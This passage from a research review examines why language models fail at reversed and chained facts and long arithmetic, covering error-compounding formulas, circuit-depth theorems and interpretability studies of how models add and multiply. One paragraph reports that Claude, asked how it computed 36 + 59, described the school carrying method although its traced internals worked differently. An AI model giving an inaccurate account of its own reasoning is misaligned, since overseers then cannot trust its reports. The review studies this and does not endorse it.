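However, where a fact is stored cannot fully explain these failures. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store first-step facts in its lower layers and second-step facts in higher ones, but its direct answers were still no better than chance. Rewarding the model for representing the middle item internally didn't help on new questions either.

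The training data may have done little to favor learning the rule over memorizing answers. Each chain had two single facts and one two-hop fact, so the ratio of two-hop to single facts was 0.5. By Wang and colleagues' count, memorizing the 450 two-hop answers takes no more storage than the 450 second copies of facts that the rule would need, so learning the rule would save no storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low and that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

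### From invented worlds to real text

As in the experiments on reversal and arithmetic, the researchers know that the test cases are new. They can also check that the model knows each part, so a wrong answer cannot come from a missing fact. In SCAN and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model starts with no knowledge.

The drawback is that the training is unlike that of a large model. SCAN's figures come from recurrent networks, which work differently from transformers, so they are weak evidence of what a current language model would do with the same commands. Wang and colleagues' facts were three tokens long, and the model trained on them many times. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern, and using two-token names only delayed the improvement.

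As with arithmetic, the successes are better evidence about large pretrained models than the failures are. Ordinary transformers can learn to join facts without writing out intermediate steps, and Llama's answers about Nadia show that an ordinary pretrained model sometimes does so. The failures depend heavily on which combinations the training data contained. If the same is true in pretraining, a large model should join facts about well-known people and places more reliably than facts about obscure ones. Its successes would then also be harder to interpret, because combinations of well-known facts are the most likely to be in the training text already.

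## Proofs about compounding errors and limited depth

Theorists have tried to prove that language models must fail once a task has enough steps. Unlike experiments, which cover only trained models, proofs can also cover models that nobody has built yet. Some of these proofs concern errors that build up over many steps, and others concern how much a network can compute before it answers.

### When small errors add up

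Dziri and colleagues accompanied their multiplication experiments with two propositions. The first covers tasks that apply one operation to n separate inputs and then combine the results. Long multiplication has this form, because anyone who can multiply 4,827 by 3, 9, 1 and 6 and add up the shifted results can multiply it by 3,916. Suppose that a model gets each part wrong with probability ε, that these errors are independent, and that the model always combines the parts correctly. All n parts are then right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If some part is wrong, the errors may still happen to cancel out, with a probability of at most cₙ, so

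$$P(\text{correct}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n + c_n\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)$$

In multiplication, cₙ shrinks rapidly as the second factor gets longer, so the chance of a correct answer tends to zero.

The second proposition covers chains, in which each step works on the result of the step before, as carrying does. Here ε is the chance of going wrong from a correct result, and c is the highest chance of getting from a wrong result back to the right one in a single step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

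$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

As n grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that c should be much smaller than ε, because a model working from a wrong number would reach the right one only by luck. If c is zero, the bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ again.

The formula makes long tasks very sensitive to the error rate:

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which half the runs succeed |
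|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

People have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around and asked how long a task a model can complete with probability s:

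$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% improves single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a test of short tasks would show little progress. But the model can then complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Under the formula, failure is inevitable only if the error rate stays constant as tasks get longer.

### Do real errors behave this way?

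The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that the model never corrects them. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. With ε at 1%, the bound on accuracy for long chains levels off at about 9% if c is 0.1%, and at 90% if c is 9%. Dziri and colleagues' argument for a tiny c considers only lucky recoveries. A model that rereads its work and fixes some mistakes could have a much larger c, and the proposition would then allow it to succeed most of the time on chains of any length.

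Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested the assumption of independence on addition. They asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many of the errors occurred at what the researchers call close carries, where a column adds to 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, for example, the units add to 9, and a model that carries anyway gives an answer in the thirties. In 11 + 19, the units add to 10, and a model that forgets to carry gives an answer in the twenties.

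The researchers assumed that a model errs independently at each close carry with the same probability p and makes no other errors, so it solves a problem with n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They took problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and set p for each model to match its overall error rate. They compared how many close carries the model got through before its first mistake with the number expected under this assumption. The two often matched well, and the match was best for the open model Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

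This supports the formula, but only for one kind of error, because the comparison excluded problems where a model failed in another way. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, in which the model in effect shifted one number sideways before adding, making the whole answer wrong. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Adding a digit therefore sometimes made a problem easier, which could not happen if every digit added the same independent risk of error.

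The close carries also show that a good fit to the formula doesn't establish what the model is doing. Someone who followed the school method and occasionally slipped would presumably make mistakes in all sorts of columns. Mistakes that cluster at 9 and 10 seem more likely to come from estimating whether the next column will produce a carry, which is hardest near the borderline. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "error-prone strategies" instead of implementing addition reliably.

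### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues suspected that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan, not because the plan is bad. To test this, they gave models the plan and all the necessary facts. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

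Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for longer than smaller ones. But without intermediate steps, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate can't account for this, because accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not count against later turns.

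One possible cause was the length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's past answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

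For these models, the errors were neither independent nor constant, and the simple formula was too optimistic. But Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before each answer had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that dropping their earlier reasoning from the context helped. Telling models to check their previous total worked much less well. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

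Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These figures are for 2025 models on an easy, repetitive task, and the researchers caution that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, errors at that rate are too rare to make a model fail consistently at multiplications that people would normally do by hand.

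### What compounding leaves unexplained

Dziri and colleagues say that their propositions apply to "any high-performant estimator of reasoning tasks". That includes both a bookkeeper who understands addition but mistypes one entry in a hundred and a system that looks up each step in a memorized table and sometimes retrieves the wrong entry. Both would be less accurate on longer problems, so a decline in accuracy with length is not evidence for one over the other.

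Proofs about compounding errors can, however, show when something else must be at work. Suppose a model solves 99% of 3 × 3-digit multiplications, each of which involves nine products of single digits. If those products were the only source of error, the error rate would be about 0.1% per product, and the model should still solve about 97% of 5 × 5-digit problems, which involve 25 products. The GPT-3 models that Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned went from nearly perfect at the trained sizes to failing at larger ones. A small, constant error rate wouldn't produce such a sharp drop, so the error rate per step must have jumped outside the training range, as one would expect if the models had learned fragments or shortcuts tied to particular sizes, or had never learned how to lay out longer problems.

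### The depth of a single pass

A model that answers immediately avoids errors in written steps, but its number of layers limits what it can compute. Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that studies networks of simple logic gates, gives a precise way to describe that limit. The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes.

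*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers stay within TC⁰ if they have a fixed number of layers and their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. The paper attributes this limit to transformers processing all tokens in parallel, which makes them practical to train on vast amounts of text. It predicts similar limits for any architecture that scales this way.

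To show that a transformer can't solve a problem, one also has to know that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved this for the usual examples. One example is deciding whether a list of n instructions for rearranging five cups in a row returns them to their original order. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the input, at most in proportion to the logarithm of its length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no transformer of the kind described can answer immediately for lists of every length. If the two classes are the same, this argument fails.

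*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* refines the TC⁰ limit in two ways. First, it proves the limit for transformers that round the result after every addition, as real hardware does, and use numbers with a fixed decimal point. It leaves open whether the limit also holds for the floating-point numbers that models normally use, if precision may grow with the input. Second, for transformers with constant precision, it proves a stricter limit that needs no unproven assumption. For long enough strings of 0s and 1s, such a transformer can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

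They also trained small transformers on the cups problem, asking where the cups ended up. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five positions at random. With written steps, the models did well. Written steps also give models more information to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which models predicted the same intermediate arrangements but could not read them back as input. This did not solve the problem, which showed that the models needed to use the intermediate results as well as train on them.

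Multiplication is different because it belongs to TC⁰. A circuit can compute all the digit products at once and add them up in a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. The theorem for logarithmic precision therefore doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying long numbers in one pass, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they tested. (The limit for constant precision does apply once the numbers are long enough, because one can use multiplication to count the 1s in a string.) GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed on three- and four-digit numbers because they hadn't learned something that the architecture allows.

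### Bounds on combining two facts

Other proofs concern function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For instance, finding somebody's grandmother means looking up a parent and then that parent's mother. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if the lists of people are large enough.

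Their proof involves three people. Grace has a list of everyone's parents, Faye has a list of everyone's mothers, and Xavier knows whose grandmother he has to find. All three can calculate as much as they like, but only Grace and Faye can send messages, and only to Xavier. Since Faye doesn't know which entry he will need, her message must be long enough for him to recover any of them, or he will sometimes get the answer wrong. In one transformer layer, attention corresponds to these messages, and the size of the layer limits how much information they can carry. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to single layers of state space models, such as Mamba.

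Real models have dozens of layers, so a second layer could look up what the first had found. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for any fixed number of layers L, and does so without unproven assumptions. It relies on the fact that in an autoregressive model, tokens cannot draw on anything that comes after them. A transformer with L layers cannot carry out a chain of compositions whose length increases with L if

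$$H d p \le n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the input.

This is an important theoretical result, but it has little bearing on the models people use. For a tiny network with two layers and a product Hdp of only 1,000, the exponent is 1/256, so the condition holds only if the input is at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens long. The required length grows extremely fast with more layers.

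These bounds also don't explain why GPT-4o could not connect Russ's spouse to her birthplace. They apply to long lists in the prompt, whereas GPT-4o had learned a few hundred invented facts in training and had many layers to combine them. When Wang and colleagues trained small transformers for long enough, the models did learn to combine facts in a single forward pass.

### How written steps lift the limit

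*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a transformer can imitate a circuit by writing out its steps. In the proof, each written token records the output of one logic gate. To compute the next gate, the model uses attention to fetch the gate's two inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and then combines them. If the number of gates is polynomial in the input length, the model needs only constant precision and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of that length.

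The proof doesn't show that one model could learn a method and apply it to longer problems, because it allows a different transformer for every input length, with the wiring of the circuit stored in the vectors that represent position.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, come closer to that. They use a single transformer for inputs of all lengths and prove that it can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Their construction idealizes the architecture a little. Attention must divide its weight equally among the tokens it selects, a token may not attend to itself, and the network must be able to normalize part of a vector separately. The power of the model depends on how much it may write:

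| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Unproven assumption behind the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot track the cups if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; only problems solvable with very little memory | Cannot find out whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another, if that needs more memory |
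| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including tracking the cups | Impossible without written steps if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | None |

A few written steps add little because there are few possible short chains. If a model can write only log n tokens, a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. The benefit comes from chains at least as long as the problem.

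### Limits on computing and limits on learning

In tasks like tracking the cups, a model may fail on a long list because it can't do enough computation. It might have learned exactly how each instruction moves the cups and still have too few layers to follow them all before answering. Failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the rule, since a model that had memorized a few short lists would fail too. The test is evidence about what the model knows only if the model can do enough computation to follow the whole list.

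However, most recorded failures occur on problems far easier than those any known theorem rules out. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test, although adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰. When the researchers replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices, the models could not multiply even two. Computer scientists generally believe that repeated multiplication of such matrices is outside TC⁰, but multiplying two takes only a small, fixed number of operations, so the depth limits in the theorems can't explain this failure. Training has taught these models to do far less in one pass than their architecture permits.

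None of the depth theorems rules out success on multiplication, puzzles or chains of facts when a model can write enough steps. But each written step is another chance to make a mistake, so the compounding formula applies again. How far a model gets then depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often it detects them, and no theorem about transformers determines those rates.

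## Looking inside models that do arithmetic

Theorems about transformers don't establish what a particular network has learned, but researchers who have its weights can investigate that directly, mostly with four tools. A probe is a simple formula, trained separately to estimate a quantity such as a carry from the network's internal activity. An attention map shows which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position. Researchers can also swap one input digit for another and see which output digits change. In activation patching, they copy a piece of internal activity from one problem into another and check whether the answer changes to match. Probes and attention maps show that information is available inside the network, while swaps and patching test whether it affects the answer.

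Small networks that add are the ones these methods have explained most fully. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer and found that it processes the digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions. They also explained why the network did badly on a rare kind of problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then trained an addition network and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, leaving no known cases in which it fails. A transformer can therefore contain a complete procedure for addition. For multiplication, the most informative study compares a network that learned the task with one that didn't.

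### Two networks, one set of problems

Bai and colleagues gave two small transformers the same 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Both networks had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. One trained on problems and answers only. The other trained with implicit chain of thought, in which the researchers removed eight tokens of the written steps after each pass through the data. They also trained a larger network on answers only, and later a fourth one with some extra help. On new problems, the networks scored as follows:

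| Training | Layers | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | about 1% |
| Answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus practice at the running total | 2 | 99% |

The small network trained only on answers got about 81% of the individual digits right, and training it for 60 passes instead of 13 didn't change this. Even if it never missed the four digits it learned, it must have averaged at least 62% on the four in the middle, where random guessing would give 10%. It had evidently learned something about the middle digits, but not how to calculate them.

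To find out what the failed network was missing, Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the input and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. Changing the units digit of a factor can affect every digit of the product through carries, and the successful network showed this pattern. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer didn't respond properly to the low digits of the factors. A probe for the running total at each place (the digit products plus the incoming carry) was also much more accurate on the successful network.

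### Storing products and fetching them

Bai and colleagues include the problem 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965. The digit products for the hundreds place are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens place totals 16, so 1 is carried to make 19, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 9.

A transformer computes something at every position in the text, even where it has nothing to write yet. The successful network uses those positions to prepare. As it reads the second factor, units first, heads in its first layer pick out pairs of digits, one from each factor. The attention maps show where it collects the pairs it will need for the hundreds digit:

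| Position in the text | Pairs that the first layer picks out there | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second factor | 3 and 5 | Hundreds place |
| Hundreds digit of the second factor | 3 and 1, 1 and 0 | Hundreds place |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 and 5, 1 and 1 | Carry from the tens |

When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and fetch what the first layer stored there. The one remaining product, 1 × 5 in the units place, has little influence on the hundreds digit, and the researchers are less sure how the network gets this product.

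The network pairs single digits and groups the pairs by place value, whereas the steps in its training data multiplied the whole first factor by one digit of the second at a time. It therefore did not simply internalize those steps.

Strictly speaking, the first layer doesn't store finished products. An attention head averages the vectors of the tokens it attends to, so what it leaves behind is essentially a blend,

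$$\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B$$

where A and B are the vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention that goes to the first. There are only a hundred pairs of digits, so later parts of the network can learn which product belongs to each blend. The successful network presumably does contain a memorized table, then, but it is the times table that children memorize too.

Bai and colleagues also found that the successful network represents digits as combinations of a few waves, including one that alternates between even and odd digits and others that repeat every five digits. In the final layer, five waves explained 99% of the variation across the ten digits. They would explain about 56% of the variation among ten random numbers, so the pattern is real. The failed network had no such obvious pattern.

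If the failed network's problem was assembling the running total, then help with that alone should be enough. The researchers tested this by adding a second term to the training error. In the earlier notation, with $t_k$ for the total at place k and $\hat t_k$ for a simple readout of it from the second layer, the new error was

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(\hat t_k-t_k\right)^2$$

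averaged over readouts from two attention heads, with λ setting the weight of the extra term. The network reached 99% without ever training on written steps, and its attention maps showed a similar scheme of storing and fetching. This supports the diagnosis, although the hint is generous, because the last digit of $t_k$ is the digit that the network has to write.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error even though much better weights exist.

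### What the 1% refers to

The 1% comes from networks of 2 and 12 layers trained from scratch only on multiplication problems. Bai and colleagues tested no deployed system, so their experiment doesn't support the claim in the University of Chicago's news article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4 and a Llama model with 90 billion weights failed, but they also note that some newer proprietary models succeed, possibly with tools.

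The University of Chicago also wrote that a model trained this way stays stuck no matter how long it trains or how large it gets. This claim is too strong even for ordinary training on answers. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion weights that leveled off at 95% accuracy. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers like their larger network, reached 29% when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone, though it had been pretrained and was given ten times as many examples.

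### A space between the digits

Ordinary training can do much better than that with the right format. Satariyan and colleagues raised their network's accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting a space between the digits. The network had six layers and 4.8 million weights. It trained on a million four-digit problems, chosen so that problems with many carries were well represented, and saw only problems and answers, with the digits in their usual order. The 89% was the best of three runs with spaces, and the other two reached 80% and 78%.

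The researchers suggest that the spaces help by giving the network a separate position for working out the next digit. A transformer predicts each token from its activity at the token before. Without spaces, the network has to use its activity at one digit both to represent that digit and to work out the next one. A space has no content of its own, so the network can use that position entirely to prepare the next digit. The researchers haven't tested this against other explanations, such as the possibility that the spaces help simply by giving the network more positions to compute at.

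At each space in the answer, the network represents the incoming carry as an angle, like the hand of a dial that turns as the carry grows. Multiplication can produce large carries, up to 30 in this data.

Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network relies on the dial. They paired problems whose digit products in the thousands place had the same or nearly the same sum, but where one problem had a carry of 5 into that place and the other had a carry of 10. If the sum is 18, for example, the digit should be 3 with a carry of 5 and 8 with a carry of 10. The researchers copied the activity at the space before the thousands digit from the problem with the smaller carry into the other one. Copying it after the third of the six layers produced the digit that fits the copied carry in 46% of cases, and copying it after the fifth layer did so in 84%. The last layer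 could still have used the rest of the problem to restore the original digit, but it usually didn't.

Since the paired problems share the same sum, the dial might hold the total (23 or 28 in the example) instead of the carry. The test also works less well for digits further left. The carry into the ten-thousands place first appears at the space before a neighboring digit and only later moves to the space before its own digit. The researchers located the carry but did not identify how the network calculates it.

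A dial would explain why the network's mistakes are nearly all off by one, since a slightly misplaced hand points to a neighboring value. The network seems to have learned an approximate version of carrying that is usually precise enough.

These results narrow Bai and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary training. Next-token prediction on answers alone can lead a small transformer to represent carries and use them. The new network had three times as many layers as their smallest and over ten times as much data, but the run without spaces had the same depth and data and failed. This suggests that the format made the difference, though the evidence is a single run. The best network still got one problem in nine wrong. All the problems had four-digit factors, so the experiment gives no evidence of length generalization.

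### Small rules in pretrained models

Networks trained only on multiplication may be a poor guide to language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined four open language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, without training them further. They found the "bag of heuristics" by narrowing down which parts of each model matter for arithmetic.

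The researchers first ran a problem such as 226 − 68 and copied in the activity from an unrelated one such as 21 + 17, one component at a time. This showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then produce most of the answer. When they kept only the important components of Llama 3 8B and replaced all other activity with its average, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favored the correct answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 units (1.5% of the layer) were enough.

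Nikankin and colleagues compared each of these units with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". They counted a match if the problems that activated the unit overlapped enough with the problems the rule applied to, and 91% of the units matched at least one rule. Then they switched off all the units that matched one kind of rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems.

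The damage followed features like evenness, which is hard to explain if the model looks up whole answers. The model also doesn't seem to use the school method, whose steps are the same for every pair of numbers. The damage was only partial because several kinds of rule contribute to each answer.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching units on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected that the model might fail where too few rules applied. On the failed problems, however, the units together promoted the correct answer a little less strongly.

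They also looked for signs that a model starts with one method and later replaces it, as Wang and colleagues' small transformers did when they moved from stored combinations to a rule. They could check this in Pythia, one of the four models, because copies from different stages of its training are public. The same kind of heuristics accounted for most of Pythia's accuracy from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and the final set built up gradually. The researchers found no competing mechanism in the copies they examined, though Pythia may have used a table of answers before it could do arithmetic well.

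### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, GPT-J and Pythia. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the internal activity for a number a fits a combination of nine quantities: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine for each of four periods T:

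$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each sine and cosine together give a position on a circle, so one can picture four dials. On the dial with period 10, the hand completes a turn every ten numbers, and its position gives the last digit. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. For 36 + 59, the dials work like this:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it implies |
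|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The linear term separates 95 from 195. In principle, the linear term and the dial with period 100 would be enough, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, so a little noise would lead to a wrong answer. On the dial with period 10, they are 36° apart.

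To test whether GPT-J uses the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the nine-part description of the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average at the best layer. Copying in the complete activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the description captured most of what the model uses. A description built from powers of the number raised it by only 3.09.

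They then followed the calculation through the model's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and the later ones, from 19 on, turn those dials into an answer.

The step in the middle remains obscure. Turning two angles into their sum calls for identities such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

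and the researchers could not isolate this calculation in the model. A network that looked up 36 + 59 in a table and then set the dials to 95 would also end up with the right dials. But the units that build the sum respond in waves to each of the two numbers separately, which is what one would expect of rotation and not of a table with an entry for every pair.

The dials and the heuristics may be two descriptions of much the same thing. A unit that responds to even numbers in effect uses the dial with period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 5 uses the dial with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that waves, which earlier researchers had also found, are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model could combine rotation with other methods.

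### A sum traced through Claude

Anthropic develops Claude, so its researchers could look inside a commercial model, which outsiders can't do. They trained a second set of units to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so that most units would respond to something a person can recognize. They then traced which of these units led to an answer, and checked the result by suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

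*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and another works out its last digit exactly. The first path gives a value near 92. The second contains a unit for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which favors answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

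The unit for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorized table, but Claude also uses it outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where predicting the next time depended on adding the length of an interval. It was also active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citation contained no addition problem, so Claude could hardly have been recalling a sum it had seen written out.

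When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It presumably learned this explanation from people's writing. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does arithmetic.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the method rather than the model. Working out the paths for a single prompt takes a person a few hours.

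### Between a table and the school method

All three studies found that language models store small facts and rules that each apply to many problems, and combine them to answer a particular one, instead of storing a table of sums. If models stored answers wherever they could, we would expect to find such a table for two-digit addition, because it should be easy to memorize. It needs only 10,000 entries, which is very little for a model with billions of weights, and most of them probably occur in the training text.

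The models don't seem to use the school method either. A pupil adds the units first and passes an exact carry to the tens. In the tracing of Claude, the estimate of the sum's size replaces the carry. This gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. If it is further off, the answer will have the right last digit but be wrong by ten.

This way of adding doesn't extend easily to longer numbers. The estimate has to be within five of the answer, whether the answer is at most 198 or in the millions. A model that relied on this method alone would do well on short sums, including ones it hadn't seen in training, and increasingly badly on long ones. Judged only by its answers, it would look much like a model that had memorized the short sums.

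These studies used short numbers, so they don't show how pretrained models handle long ones. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that a model processes as a single token, up to about 1,000 for Llama 3 8B, and warn that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise expect such models to need further algorithms for putting the digits together. Their own account was also less complete for multiplying a number by 1.5 than for addition. In the multiplication task, the dials raised the score of the right answer by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for a general statistical summary of the same size.

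## Deployed models on reversed and chained facts

Outsiders can study most commercial models only by asking questions and checking the answers. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in 2023 to see whether the failure they had produced with invented celebrities also occurred with real ones.

### Celebrities and their parents

"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. When asked to name each celebrity's mother and father, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

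The scoring was fairly generous. Because GPT-4 might correctly name the celebrity's sibling instead, the researchers asked each reverse question ten times and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. They also report a figure of 28%, apparently the average success rate for a single attempt.

The choice of pairs, however, made the gap look larger. The reverse test included only parents whom GPT-4 had named correctly, so its forward score on these pairs was necessarily 100%. If luck plays any part in a model's answers, this selection produces a gap even in a model that is equally good in both directions.

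However, selection can't explain the whole gap. There were about 2,000 parents to name, so the researchers dropped roughly 430 pairs. Even if GPT-4 had named the right child for all the dropped pairs, its reverse score over the full set would have been only 47%, compared with 79% forwards. It probably would have failed on most of them.

Naming the child is also a harder question than naming the parent. "Jennifer Lawrence's mother" picks out one woman, but many people are called Karen Lawrence, and a model asked to name her child has to guess which one is meant. GPT-4 may also have learned during fine-tuning not to give out information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked that possibility with Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such fine-tuning, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

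The more serious problem is that GPT-4's training text is unknown. The researchers suspected that it rarely put the parent's name first. If so, the failures are examples of the reversal curse. But if the text often put the parent first, they need another explanation. The result is what one would expect from the experiments on invented facts, but it adds little evidence about the cause.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's 2023 answers about Tom Cruise. These answers are fine as an illustration, but they aren't evidence about newer models.

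### Stored facts and recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate two kinds of failure in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have stored the fact that it was Oasis, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that question.

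The researchers used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each connecting two items in a passage. A direct question mentions the item that comes first in the passage and asks for the second, while a reverse question does the opposite.

To test storage, the researchers gave the model the passage up to just before the second item and had it complete the sentence. In another version, they ended the passage with a question about the missing item. Both tasks resemble the context in which the model presumably learned the fact. To test knowledge, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions, two direct and two reverse, in different wordings.

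The model answered everything eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to q, leaving out the few that couldn't be marked clearly right or wrong, then

$$\text{stored: }\ \max_{q\,\in\,\text{2 storage tasks}} g(q)>\tfrac12\qquad\qquad \text{known: }\ \min_{q\,\in\,\text{4 questions}} g(q)>\tfrac12$$

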